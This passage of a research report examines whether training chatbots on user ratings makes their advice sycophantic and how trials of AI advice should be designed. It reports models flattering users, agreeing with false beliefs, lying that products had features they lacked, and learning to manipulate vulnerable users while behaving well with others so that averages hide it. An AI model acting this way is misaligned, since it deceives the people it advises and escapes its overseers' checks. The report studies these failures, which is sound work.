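With a penalty weight of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. With a smaller penalty, it almost always gives the answer that a modest majority prefers, whichever answer that is. If 60% of the raters had preferred the suggestion to apologise, the same training would have almost eliminated the flattering answer. The result also depends on how often the model gave each answer before training. A model that originally gave answer A only 1% of the time would end up giving it about 37% of the time, even with the smallest penalty in the table.

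Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In real training, a model chooses among countless possible answers, and developers combine several reward signals and stop training well before the mathematical optimum.

They also checked real reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and on the rest it made agreement less common.

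An experiment with real users found a similar effect. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained new versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that people had given to chatbots in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people, from 52 countries, talked to the original and new versions in a single session, without knowing which was which. They preferred the new versions, whose replies were also more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to encourage a relationship with the user. The experiment did not measure what happened to the participants afterwards.

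Sycophancy can also arise without preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards a wrong answer suggested in the question, and leaned further if the suggestion came from a professor. They rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected, but this behavior appeared in every later version, including some that developers had trained only to imitate good answers. Removing preference training would therefore probably not eliminate sycophancy.

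### Do people prefer advice that serves them badly?

Some trials covered earlier suggest that people's ratings of AI help can be a poor guide to its results. People found ChatGPT's advice about a donation far more convincing than another participant's but did not give clearly different amounts. Turkish pupils did not notice that a chatbot had lowered their exam marks. The most direct evidence about sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

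In the most realistic experiment, run before October 2025, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, earlier version) randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants answered questions straight afterwards, with no later follow-up.

| Rating on a seven-point scale | Difference with the agreeable chatbot (95% confidence interval) |
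|---|---|
| How right they had been in the conflict | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Training could amplify the difference in quality ratings, even though it looks small. By a rough calculation from the figures, if you picked one person from each group at random, the one with the agreeable chatbot would give the higher rating about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the worked example. However, raters in preference training compare two answers to the same question, which could widen or narrow the gap.

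The other two experiments used written conflicts in which most people on an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. The effects on willingness to make amends were at least twice as large in these experiments. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

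These experiments show that people can prefer advice that makes them less willing to make peace. They don't show that an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot. The experiments had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval, which made a neutral group hard to design. In the live experiment, the critical chatbot also told people they were in the wrong whether or not they were, and an apology isn't always the right outcome. The researchers didn't check whether the relationships recovered.

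Anthropic's researchers looked for a similar conflict in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from its consumer app by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgment, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner messages that Claude had written. The most common kind of severe case, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

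To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have acted on false beliefs, but it was well below average when they had sent messages Claude had written or adopted its judgments in ways that appeared to conflict with their own values.

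The low ratings for messages people regretted are less informative than they look, because the classifier identified those messages partly by expressions of regret. Still, the contrast with the high ratings would make sense if people rate advice lower once they realise it went wrong, and some never realise. The data can't show that harmful advice caused the high ratings, because users chose whether to rate a conversation and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

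Anthropic's actual training signal looked better than users' raw ratings. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit these behaviours, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to pick the best. This selection did not make harmful replies much more or less common. Unlike users, who apparently preferred such replies, the preference model did not favour them, but it did little to discourage them.

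### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

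OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is the clearest public case of user approval misleading a developer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher information, and OpenAI thinks the changes may have together caused the problem. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

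Thumbs data can have other biases that matter for advice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tried to predict which replies users of a commercial chatbot would approve of, and found that they rarely gave a thumbs up to an early clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer. A model trained on approval would therefore learn to answer at length rather than ask. Many people in the Oxford trial left out a symptom that the chatbot needed, so such training could discourage questions that might have helped them.

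### Feedback after the consequences

One way to fix this is to ask people for their opinion later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version without the wait, in which raters see a simulated outcome before giving their opinion.

Researchers trained small Llama models to advise a shopper, played by a larger Llama model. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper chose a product and rated the chatbot, either immediately or after learning whether the product met its needs. As training continued, the models trained on immediate ratings got higher ratings, but their shoppers made worse purchases. In one example, a model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, when neither did. A model trained on the later ratings told the shopper that none of the televisions had it.

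The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to shop with a Llama 3 8B model trained one way or the other. A purchase scored −1 if the product didn't meet the person's needs and up to 1 if it met them at the lowest available price. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
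| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

On average, people given the model trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing. Yet before they learned the outcome, they were as satisfied as the people who got honest advice. The two models differed only in the feedback used to train them, so the experiment is good evidence that the training caused the difference in purchases.

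The purchases were fictional, though, and everyone took part in a single session. Hindsight also exposes bad advice unusually well in this task, because a shopper who unpacks a television can soon see that the chatbot lied. Someone who follows advice to stay in a job will never see how leaving would have turned out. In Anthropic's study, most people who had acted on false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, so a rating collected then would not have revealed the mistake.

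Using a simulator avoids the wait for real outcomes, but the simulator has to predict them. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do limited damage because the chatbot's claims can't make the prediction more favorable. They are right about exaggerated claims, but a model could still learn to recommend blunt messages if the simulator wrongly predicts that friends nearly always forgive them.

### Expert rubrics and corrected rewards

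Developers can also have experts list what a good answer should contain, then reward the model for including those things. For a question about a severe headache, the list might include asking how suddenly the pain began. Such a list can reward a useful question that an impatient user would rate poorly. Shapira and colleagues suggest that explicit rules could help developers avoid passing raters' biases on to the model.

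However, experts still judge the answer rather than its consequences. In the Kenyan clinics, doctors gave better ratings to notes written with AI, but the benefit to patients remained uncertain. Experts also disagree with each other. In the UK trial of personal advice, the professionals often disagreed about which messages were harmful.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more limited correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the worked example, subtracting 0.41 from answer A's score would leave the model at even odds. This prevents training from making the model more sycophantic but doesn't make it less sycophantic than it was at the start. They prove that their penalty is the smallest change that achieves this, but they have not tested it in training. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false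 belief, which is feasible for "Nice is the capital of France" but much harder for "I did nothing wrong".

### Training on measured outcomes

Meta has trained a model on what people did instead of what they said they liked. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used past advertisements that differed only in wording and treated the version with more clicks per view as preferred. They then trained a reward model and a chatbot in the usual way.

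Between February and April 2024, a trial randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to one of two writing assistants based on Llama 2. One had only learned to imitate good advertisements, and the other had additional training on clicks. Over ten weeks, advertisers using the assistant with additional training got 6.7% more clicks per view than the others. This shows that developers can train a model on a measured outcome and improve that outcome in real use.

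But advertisements are much easier to score than advice. Thousands of people may see the same text, and each clicks or doesn't within seconds. Even so, Meta could not train on sales, the outcome advertisers care about most, because purchases were too rare and the data too noisy. A click can also benefit the advertiser without benefiting the person who clicked.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) shows more clearly the risk of rewarding the wrong outcome. It describes a reward model trained on more than 56,000 political conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's beliefs. This kind of training could make models substantially more persuasive. Changing someone's mind is a real, measurable effect, but a developer who rewarded it would get more of it whether or not the new belief was true.

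### What it would cost to train on people's lives

The most obvious drawback of measuring outcomes is the delay. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or one every ten weeks. If it had waited six months to find out whether advice worked, the results would have applied to a version it had already replaced at least twice.

Real outcomes are also much noisier than ratings. About 200 comparisons are enough to reliably detect that 60% of raters prefer one answer. If one answer raised the share of people who resolved a dispute from 50% to 52%, detecting the difference would take about 20,000 people, because so much else affects whether a dispute ends well. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimising models for well-being, acknowledges that long-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into frequent training signals.

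More data would not remove every error. People with minor problems tend to do well whatever a chatbot tells them, so a model trained on raw outcomes might learn to give everyone the advice that suits minor problems. *CharacterFlywheel* reports a similar problem with thumbs data, where reward models learned to recognise kinds of conversation that tended to get good ratings instead of judging the replies. To avoid such errors, a developer would have to randomly vary the advice given to similar people, which raises ethical problems if one version might be harmful.

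Collecting the outcomes would also intrude on people's privacy. To learn whether advice about a marriage or a debt worked, a company would have to contact the user months later or get access to other records. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what users did next. Asking for consent would help, but the people who agree may differ from those who don't.

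Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as good. A model rewarded for saving relationships might urge people to stay with abusive partners, and one rewarded for raising incomes might discourage people from becoming nurses. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI can disempower people by replacing their values with its own, even with good intentions. Letting users choose their own goals reduces this problem, but it makes outcomes harder to compare, and the model could still influence which goals they choose.

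That possibility is part of a wider risk that a model learns to change the measurement rather than the person's situation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly have revealed the problem.

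Waiting for outcomes would not prevent this if users report the outcomes themselves. A career coach trained to maximise the share of goals people reach could talk them into setting easier ones. A therapy chatbot trained on symptom questionnaires could teach people to describe the same feelings more cheerfully. Court records, supervised exams and blind medical assessments are harder for a chatbot to influence, but they cover only a small part of what people ask chatbots about.

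### What ratings get right

Developers have good reasons to keep using user ratings. Some people want comfort after a bereavement or a clear explanation of a letter from the tax office, and their satisfaction is much of what makes the answer good. Correct advice is useless if it is so cold or confusing that nobody reads it. Ratings are also quick and cheap to collect, and they let users object when a developer is wrong about what is good for them.

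Measures of approval often track quality as well. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured the truth on most questions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, predictions of users' approval largely agreed with the reward model that the developers already used. The developers still judged approval unsuitable as a direct training target, and used the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

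People may also reasonably want to hand over some decisions. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings for such conversations could reflect a robust desire to defer. Someone who has a chatbot write an awkward message and is glad to have sent it has lost nothing by not writing it themselves. The case against relying on ratings is strongest for people who would change their minds if they knew more, such as the shoppers who were told that a television had a feature it lacked.

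### Did the training cause the disappointing results?

Many trials have found that a chatbot people liked did little for them. These trials can't show that preference training was the cause, because they compared the chatbot with a search engine, a workbook or a conversation about hobbies rather than with a chatbot trained differently. Even a model trained entirely on outcomes might have struggled with users who left out symptoms, as in the Oxford trial, or who had few problems that advice could fix, as in the UK trial of personal advice.

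Developers may not need to change the training, since giving the model different instructions and teachers' notes was enough to prevent the harm to exam marks in the Turkish maths trial.

To find out what training contributes, researchers would have to randomly assign users to models that differ only in their training signal, then measure the users' outcomes. The experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closest to this design, and three other studies include parts of it.

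| Study | How the models differed | What researchers measured in people |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Training on ratings from before or after a simulated outcome | Whether fictional purchases met the buyer's needs |
| Jiang and colleagues | With or without additional training on clicks | Clicks on real advertisements over ten weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues, *PRISM-X* | With or without additional training on preferences | Ratings, rankings and what people said they would pay |
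| OpenAI's test before the April 2025 update | Several changes at once | Thumbs up and down, preferences and usage |

OpenAI's test shows that a company can already compare models on real users before a release. A few changes could make it a much better trial. The company could train two copies of the same model, one on ratings that users give immediately and one on ratings that similar users give a month later, and randomly assign people to them. After three months, it could check how people in both groups were doing, using records where people agree to share them. If people with the second model fared better, developers would have good reason to accept slower feedback. If the groups fared about the same, and the trial was large enough to detect a worthwhile difference, the delay and intrusion would be much harder to justify.

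## How should future trials attribute the effects they find?

If a trial gave each person one of two versions of a model that differed only in training, researchers could attribute any clear difference in outcomes between the groups to the training. Most trials compare an AI with something that differs from it in many ways, such as a waitlist or a search engine. These trials can show that having the AI helped, but not which part of it helped.

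### What "having the AI" includes

Suppose someone in a dispute with a manager talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes and gets on better at work a month later. The advice may have helped, but so might talking without being rushed, or spending 20 minutes on a problem they had been avoiding. They may also have tried harder because they expected the AI to help. The advice may have been easier to act on because it came as a clear list of next steps rather than a long email. If a coach also checked in each week, that human support could explain the improvement.

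Researchers can separate these parts by choosing what the control group gets.

| The control group gets | What the difference between groups then measures | What can still confuse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything that comes with the AI | All the parts are mixed together |
| A chat with the same AI on another topic | Discussing the problem and getting advice on it | Thinking about the problem may help without advice |
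| The same model, told to discuss the problem but not advise | The advice | The model's questions may hint at advice |
| A fixed text with the same advice | The conversation | A conversation usually takes longer |
| An equally long task on the same problem, such as writing about it | What the AI adds to time spent on the problem | People may expect more from an AI |
| A human adviser | Whether the AI does better than that person | The person may know less or say less |
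| The same advice with a different label | Expectations about AI | People may not believe the label |
| The same advice in a different layout | The interface | One layout may take longer to read |
| The same human support without the AI | What the AI adds to the support | Staff may work harder when they have no AI |

In the UK trial of personal advice, the control group chatted about hobbies, so the trial could not separate the effect of the advice from the effect of thinking about a personal problem. A third group could have discussed their problems with a version of GPT-4o that gave no advice.

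A single trial can contain both strong and weak comparisons. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,400 US adults. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with an AI that was sycophantic, challenging or neutral. A fourth group only filled in surveys at the start and end. Comparing the three AI groups with each other isolates the effect of the AI's manner, but comparing any of them with the fourth group mixes the effect of the AI with that of 12 sessions of thinking about personal problems.

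A trial of career reflection by Soh and colleagues, described in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), avoided this problem. Everyone did the same reflection activities over four days, either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or on a plain journaling page, and the researchers followed them up a month later. People who had used the agent ended the programme less committed to their career plans. The activities themselves cannot explain this difference, because both groups did them. (Whether it is a bad result depends on the plans.)

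Researchers can sometimes rule out a component as the cause of an effect just by measuring it. In the Kenyan clinic trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so longer visits are unlikely to explain the better notes.

Not every trial needs to identify which part of an intervention produced the effect. A clinic deciding whether to buy a tool mainly needs to know whether the whole package works better than the clinic's current practice. Testing the components separately matters more when one of them costs less on its own. If 20 minutes of writing about a dispute helps as much as 20 minutes with a chatbot, people can get the same benefit without paying for the chatbot.

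### A conversation against a fixed text

An experiment from September 2026 shows how much a fixed text can isolate and what it can miss. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot changes which values people prioritize. In a single session, 200 US adults read three dilemmas that strangers had posted online, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each one, they wrote advice to the stranger and answered a questionnaire about their own values.

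Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For up to ten minutes, 150 people discussed the second dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The chatbots were told to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 people read a fixed text of about 350 words that the researchers had compiled from the same three models' output. The text appeared on the same screen, under the same "AI assistant" heading.

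Immediately afterwards, people who had chatted gave more priority to personal interests, mainly achievement and status, relative to social ones. This shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations larger than in the group that read the text, depending on the chatbot. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, so the researchers would have reported no clear effect if they had measured values only at the end of the session.

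Both groups read AI-written text and knew it came from an AI, so neither the AI authorship nor people's knowledge of it can explain the difference. People also rated the fixed text about as favourably as the chatbots. However, the second stage took a median of 3.7 minutes longer with a chatbot, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time.

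The content also differed, since the fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while a chatbot could bring up new ones. A better control group would read the messages a chatbot sent to another participant, and spend as long on them as that participant spent chatting. Both groups would then get the same content and the same amount of time, but only one would chat with the chatbot.

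The experiment also did not score what people recommended to the strangers. It shows a brief change in stated priorities, which may or may not have changed any decision.

### Who people think is advising them

When a trial compares an AI adviser with a human one, participants have to believe that the human adviser is human. In the experiment on donating part of a £97 prize, Maier and colleagues told everyone truthfully whether they would chat with a person or with ChatGPT. Everyone assigned to ChatGPT believed this, but only 64% of those assigned to a person did, so about a third of the human-adviser group may have been judging what they took to be an AI.

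The main results were the same when the researchers looked only at participants who had believed what they were told about the adviser. This is reassuring, but the researchers did not randomly assign belief. An adviser who made typing errors or told a personal story may have been more convincing as a human and may also have advised people differently.

To isolate the effect of people's expectations, researchers could give everyone the same advice and randomly label it as coming from a person or an AI. They can do this without lying if they use only recommendations that a person and an AI have both made. The comparison would measure the effect of the label, separately from whether people or AI systems give better advice.

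### Assigned, used and followed

Trials can estimate the effect of being assigned the AI, of using it, or of following its advice. Only assignment is random, so researchers should report its effect first. *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a trial of the Flourish app with students, did this by including every participant in the analysis, however little they used the app.

The effect of using an AI assistant is often fairly easy to estimate. In the Kenyan business trial, at least 85% of the owners offered the assistant used it, and average results across everyone offered it improved by 0.05 standard deviations. If the offer had no effect on owners who never opened the assistant, and no owner in the control group had it, then users account for the whole improvement. The average effect on users was therefore at most 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.06 standard deviations.

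The effect of following advice is harder, because people in the control group may do the same thing without the advice. Suppose 70% of people with a chatbot ask their manager for a meeting, and 40% of the control group do. About 40% of people would have asked anyway and 30% would not ask in either case. The remaining 30% ask only because they got the chatbot. Researchers call them **compliers**. If the chatbot makes no difference to anyone else, the compliers must account for the whole difference between the groups:

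complier effect = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in the share who follow

If average well-being is 0.06 higher in the chatbot group, the complier effect is 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 0.20.

The formula requires more than random assignment. The chatbot must affect the outcome only by getting people to take the action, so the formula fails if the conversation also affects the outcome by comforting them. Nobody can do the opposite of what their assignment encourages, such as by asking for a meeting only if they don't get the chatbot. The action must also be the same in both groups.

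Luettgau and colleagues report the figures needed to try this on the UK trial. At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, a difference of 16.1 percentage points. Well-being was 0.02 lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

| | Effect of assignment | Divided by 0.161 |
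|---|---|---|
| Estimate | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Lower end | −0.07 | −0.43 |
| Upper end | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Dividing by 0.161 multiplies the estimate and its range by about six. A range that excluded all but a tiny benefit then includes both considerable harm and moderate benefit. The true range is even wider because the 0.161 is uncertain.

But even this wide range does not estimate the effect of following personal advice, because the two groups followed different advice. The same person might have joined a choir if assigned to the hobby group and confronted a sibling if assigned to an advice group. The assignment would have changed what they did, but the formula assumes it had no effect on them because they would have "followed the advice" either way. More than half the participants could be in this position, so researchers cannot attribute the whole difference in well-being to the other 16%.

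The conversation could also affect well-being directly, as it did when it lowered well-being immediately afterwards. If a dip of even 0.01 had remained at the follow-up, dividing by 0.161 would have turned it into an error of 0.06.

Researchers could make the formula usable in a later trial by choosing one action in advance, such as asking for a meeting with the manager. All participants would discuss the same kind of dispute with the same chatbot, but it would advise only a randomly chosen half to ask for the meeting. Researchers would then check who in each group had asked.

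### How many people a trial needs

Many trials of AI advice are too small to detect the effects they could plausibly find. In the Kenyan clinics, treatment failed for about 2.0% of patients without AI. Suppose AI advice could reduce this to 1.5%, which is close to what the researchers estimated. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

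Here p₁ is 0.020 and p₂ is 0.015. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, so it would detect a real reduction of this size four times out of five. The result is 7.85 × 0.0344 ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per group.

This assumes that patients' results are independent, which is not true when patients share a clinician. If 1% of the variation in results lies between clinicians (an **intra-cluster correlation** of 0.01), and each clinician sees 94 patients as in the Kenyan trial, researchers have to multiply the sample by 1 + (94 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.93. They would need about 20,800 patients per group, or nearly 42,000 in all, and more than 440 clinicians. On the same assumptions, a trial the size of the Kenyan one would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting the reduction.

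Recruiting more clinicians helps much more than recruiting more patients for each one. With this correlation, doubling the number of clinicians doubles the amount of information, while doubling the number of patients per clinician increases it by only about a third.

Failures were also rarer than Agweyu and colleagues had expected, which is a common reason trials end up too small. Researchers could run a short pilot to measure how often the outcome occurs, or recruit patients at higher risk. The second option is cheaper, but the result may not apply to patients at lower risk.

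### When an intermediate outcome is enough

A trial can be much smaller if it measures an earlier or more common outcome. Researchers often choose one that comes between the advice and the result they care about, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a parent's intention to vaccinate a child.

An intermediate outcome can replace the final one when good evidence shows that changing it changes the final one. For example, researchers testing an HPV vaccine chatbot can count vaccinations instead of waiting decades to count cancers, because other studies have already shown that the vaccine prevents them. Intention to vaccinate does not meet this standard, since chatbots in the trial led from the University of Pennsylvania raised intentions at first but did not increase vaccinations.

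AI can improve a measure without improving the outcome researchers care about, even when the two are usually correlated. Pupils who do well on practice problems usually do well in exams, yet an AI tutor in Turkey more than doubled practice marks without raising exam marks. The tutor raised practice marks in a way that didn't depend on pupils learning more. This is a particular danger with LLMs because they can write the notes, essays or plans that researchers grade.

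Agweyu and colleagues suggest that better notes and treatment plans may eventually lead to better health. They also note that it is hard to choose an outcome for a tool that advises on every disease, since measures for one disease miss most of the tool's value and deaths are too rare to use. A reasonable compromise is to have doctors independently reassess a random sample of patients, without seeing the original notes or knowing whose care involved AI. This would measure the quality of care much more directly than rating the notes.

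Researchers cannot observe some outcomes, such as what a person held on bail would have done if released, so they have to compare groups less directly.

Intermediate outcomes are worth collecting even when they cannot replace the final one, because they help explain a null result. The Oxford trial was informative because the researchers could see that chatbots often named a relevant condition that users then left out of their answers.

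It is harder to show that an intermediate step caused the final result. Schimpf and colleagues planned their trial of an AI career coach partly to test whether feeling accountable explained people's progress. They calculated that they needed about 351 people in the final analysis to test this reliably, and ended up with 323. The main problem, however, is that they randomized who got the coach but not how accountable people felt, so people who felt more accountable may have been more determined anyway. A larger sample would not have solved this. A stronger test would randomly vary accountability itself, for instance by telling only half of the coach's users that it will ask about their progress.

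### Control groups that already use AI

Control groups without AI are increasingly difficult to find. If a fifth of the control patients in the example above got equally good advice from another AI, the difference between the groups would shrink from 0.5 to 0.4 percentage points. The trial would then need about 31,600 patients per group instead of 20,800.

Some of this exposure is accidental. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult, and 306 visits involved more than one clinical officer. In the UK trial, the researchers excluded seven people who appeared to be using another LLM to write their messages.

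It is usually better to let participants in both groups use chatbots as they normally would, and to record that use, than to ban chatbots. A ban would be hard to enforce and would make the control group less like ordinary people. Without a ban, the trial measures what a particular AI adds to the help people already get, and the records can help explain a null result.

### Dropout and self-report

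Even modest dropout can overturn a result. Suppose 1,000 people get a chatbot and 1,000 do not, and 100 in each group don't answer the final survey. Among those who answer, 60% of the chatbot group and 55% of the control group have resolved their problem. If all the nonrespondents in the chatbot group failed and all those in the control group succeeded, the real difference would be 5.5 points in favour of the control group. In the opposite case, it would be 14.5 points in favour of the chatbot. Neither extreme is likely, but reporting both shows how much the conclusion depends on the missing answers.

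Long studies of chatbot users can lose far more people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which was not a randomized trial, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to AI characters. After about a year, only 439 (37.1%) answered again. The researchers tried to correct for this by estimating who was likely to return, but the correction works only if their model of why people leave is right. They also kept the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, as a trial should.

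Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it. To bring people back for the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues raised the pay from at least £12 an hour to £18.

To reduce self-report bias, researchers can use records where they exist, or ask about specific events ("Did you meet your manager, and on what date?") instead of whether the advice helped. They can also include a question about something the advice should not affect. If people who got help with a parking fine also report that their neighbours have become quieter, researchers have reason to doubt the other answers.

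### Subgroups and sponsors

When a trial finds little effect on average, a statistically significant result in one subgroup is not enough to show that the AI helps that group more than others. Suppose the AI helps women by 6 points and men by 3, each with a margin of error of 5. The result is statistically significant for women and not for men, but the difference between them is 3 points with a margin of error of about 7, so the trial has not shown that the AI works better for women. Detecting a difference between two subgroups of equal size takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect as large as that difference.

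Testing many subgroups makes false positives likely. Across 20 independent comparisons with no real differences, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level is 64%. Researchers should therefore name a few subgroups in advance, as was done in the Kenyan business trial, give a reason for each, and test directly whether the effect differs between subgroups.

Registration only helps if it happens before a trial begins. The Chinese triage trial, the Israeli trial of Kai and the Ugandan business trial were all registered after they had begun.

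Companies will probably have to help with many trials, since they control the models and often the data. To keep a company from controlling the results too, an agreement signed before the trial should give independent researchers the full data and the right to publish whatever they find. It should also bar the company from ending the trial early because the results look bad.

### Models that change during or after a trial

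The Kenyan clinic trial stopped enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results appeared in a journal in June 2026. By the time readers see results like these, they may be choosing among models that did not exist when the trial began.

A model's error rate soon goes out of date, but findings about how people use its advice should last longer. This is another reason to measure each step between the question and the outcome. With participants' consent, researchers could also save their messages and send the opening ones to each new model. They would learn whether the model's first reply had improved, but not how people would have responded to it.

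Models can also change during a trial. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often update commercial models without publishing what changed, and that a name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions. Researchers can use one version throughout, which gives a clear answer about that version, or test the service as the company updates it, which is closer to what users get. Researchers who do the latter should record the date of every conversation and keep randomizing people to both groups throughout the trial, so that an update does not affect only one group.

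Several designs can keep up better than a single trial of a single model.

A **platform trial** runs continuously and compares several treatments with one shared control group. Researchers can add or drop treatments along the way. With 1,000 people per group, testing three models this way would take 4,000 people, compared with 6,000 for three separate trials. Researchers should compare a newly added model only with control participants who enrolled while that model was being tested, because earlier participants may have had worse search engines and less experience with AI.

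A **randomized rollout** suits an organisation that plans to introduce a tool anyway but cannot do it everywhere at once. A lottery decides which clinics, courts or classes go first, and the others serve as the control group until their turn. The trial across 19 universities worked this way. Once everyone has the tool, no control group remains, so a three-month rollout cannot cleanly measure the effect after a year.

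Similarly, a company that replaces a model can leave a small random share of users on the old version for a few months. This would show whether the update helped, but not whether either version is better than no AI.

None of these designs makes slow outcomes arrive faster, but a platform can at least show whether successive models are getting better.

### What trial reports should contain

CONSORT is the main reporting standard for randomized trials in health. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, a checklist of 30 items. New items cover what each group actually received, what other care they got during the trial, and how the researchers handled missing data. For a chatbot trial, "other care" should include other chatbots. The checklist also covers the funders' role and the researchers' conflicts of interest.

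CONSORT-AI added 14 items for trials of AI to the 2010 CONSORT reporting guidelines, which the 2025 version has since replaced. In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) ask researchers to state which version of the AI they used, what information went into it and what came out. They also ask how people used the output in their decisions, what errors the AI made, and whether others can access the AI. The standard predates ChatGPT and doesn't cover systems that keep learning from new data, because there were no real examples in healthcare at the time.

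Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports of 73 trials of generative AI in medicine, published up to April 2026, against CONSORT-AI.

| What the report should describe | Share of reports that fully did so |
|---|---|
| What the AI produces | 95% |
| How its output contributed to decisions | 51% |
| Errors the AI made, or why nobody analysed them | 36% |
| The version of the AI | 23% |
| How researchers handled poor-quality or missing input | 0% |

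These figures somewhat understate how much the reports disclosed, because a report had to cover every part of an item to count. To meet the version item, for instance, it had to state both the version and whether it changed during the trial. An earlier review of 65 AI trials, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, found that the typical report met 90% of CONSORT-AI, but it too found that many left out the version.

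The last row shows zero partly because the standard was written for AI that reads scans, where poor-quality input means something like a blurred image. With a chatbot, poor-quality input could mean a patient leaving out a symptom, as many people did in the Oxford trial. The item should therefore stay in the standard but be reworded for chatbots.

All 23 trial reports on AI for clinicians explained how the AI's output contributed to decisions, but only 6 of 38 reports on AI for patients and other laypeople did. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether advice failed because it was bad or because people didn't follow it.

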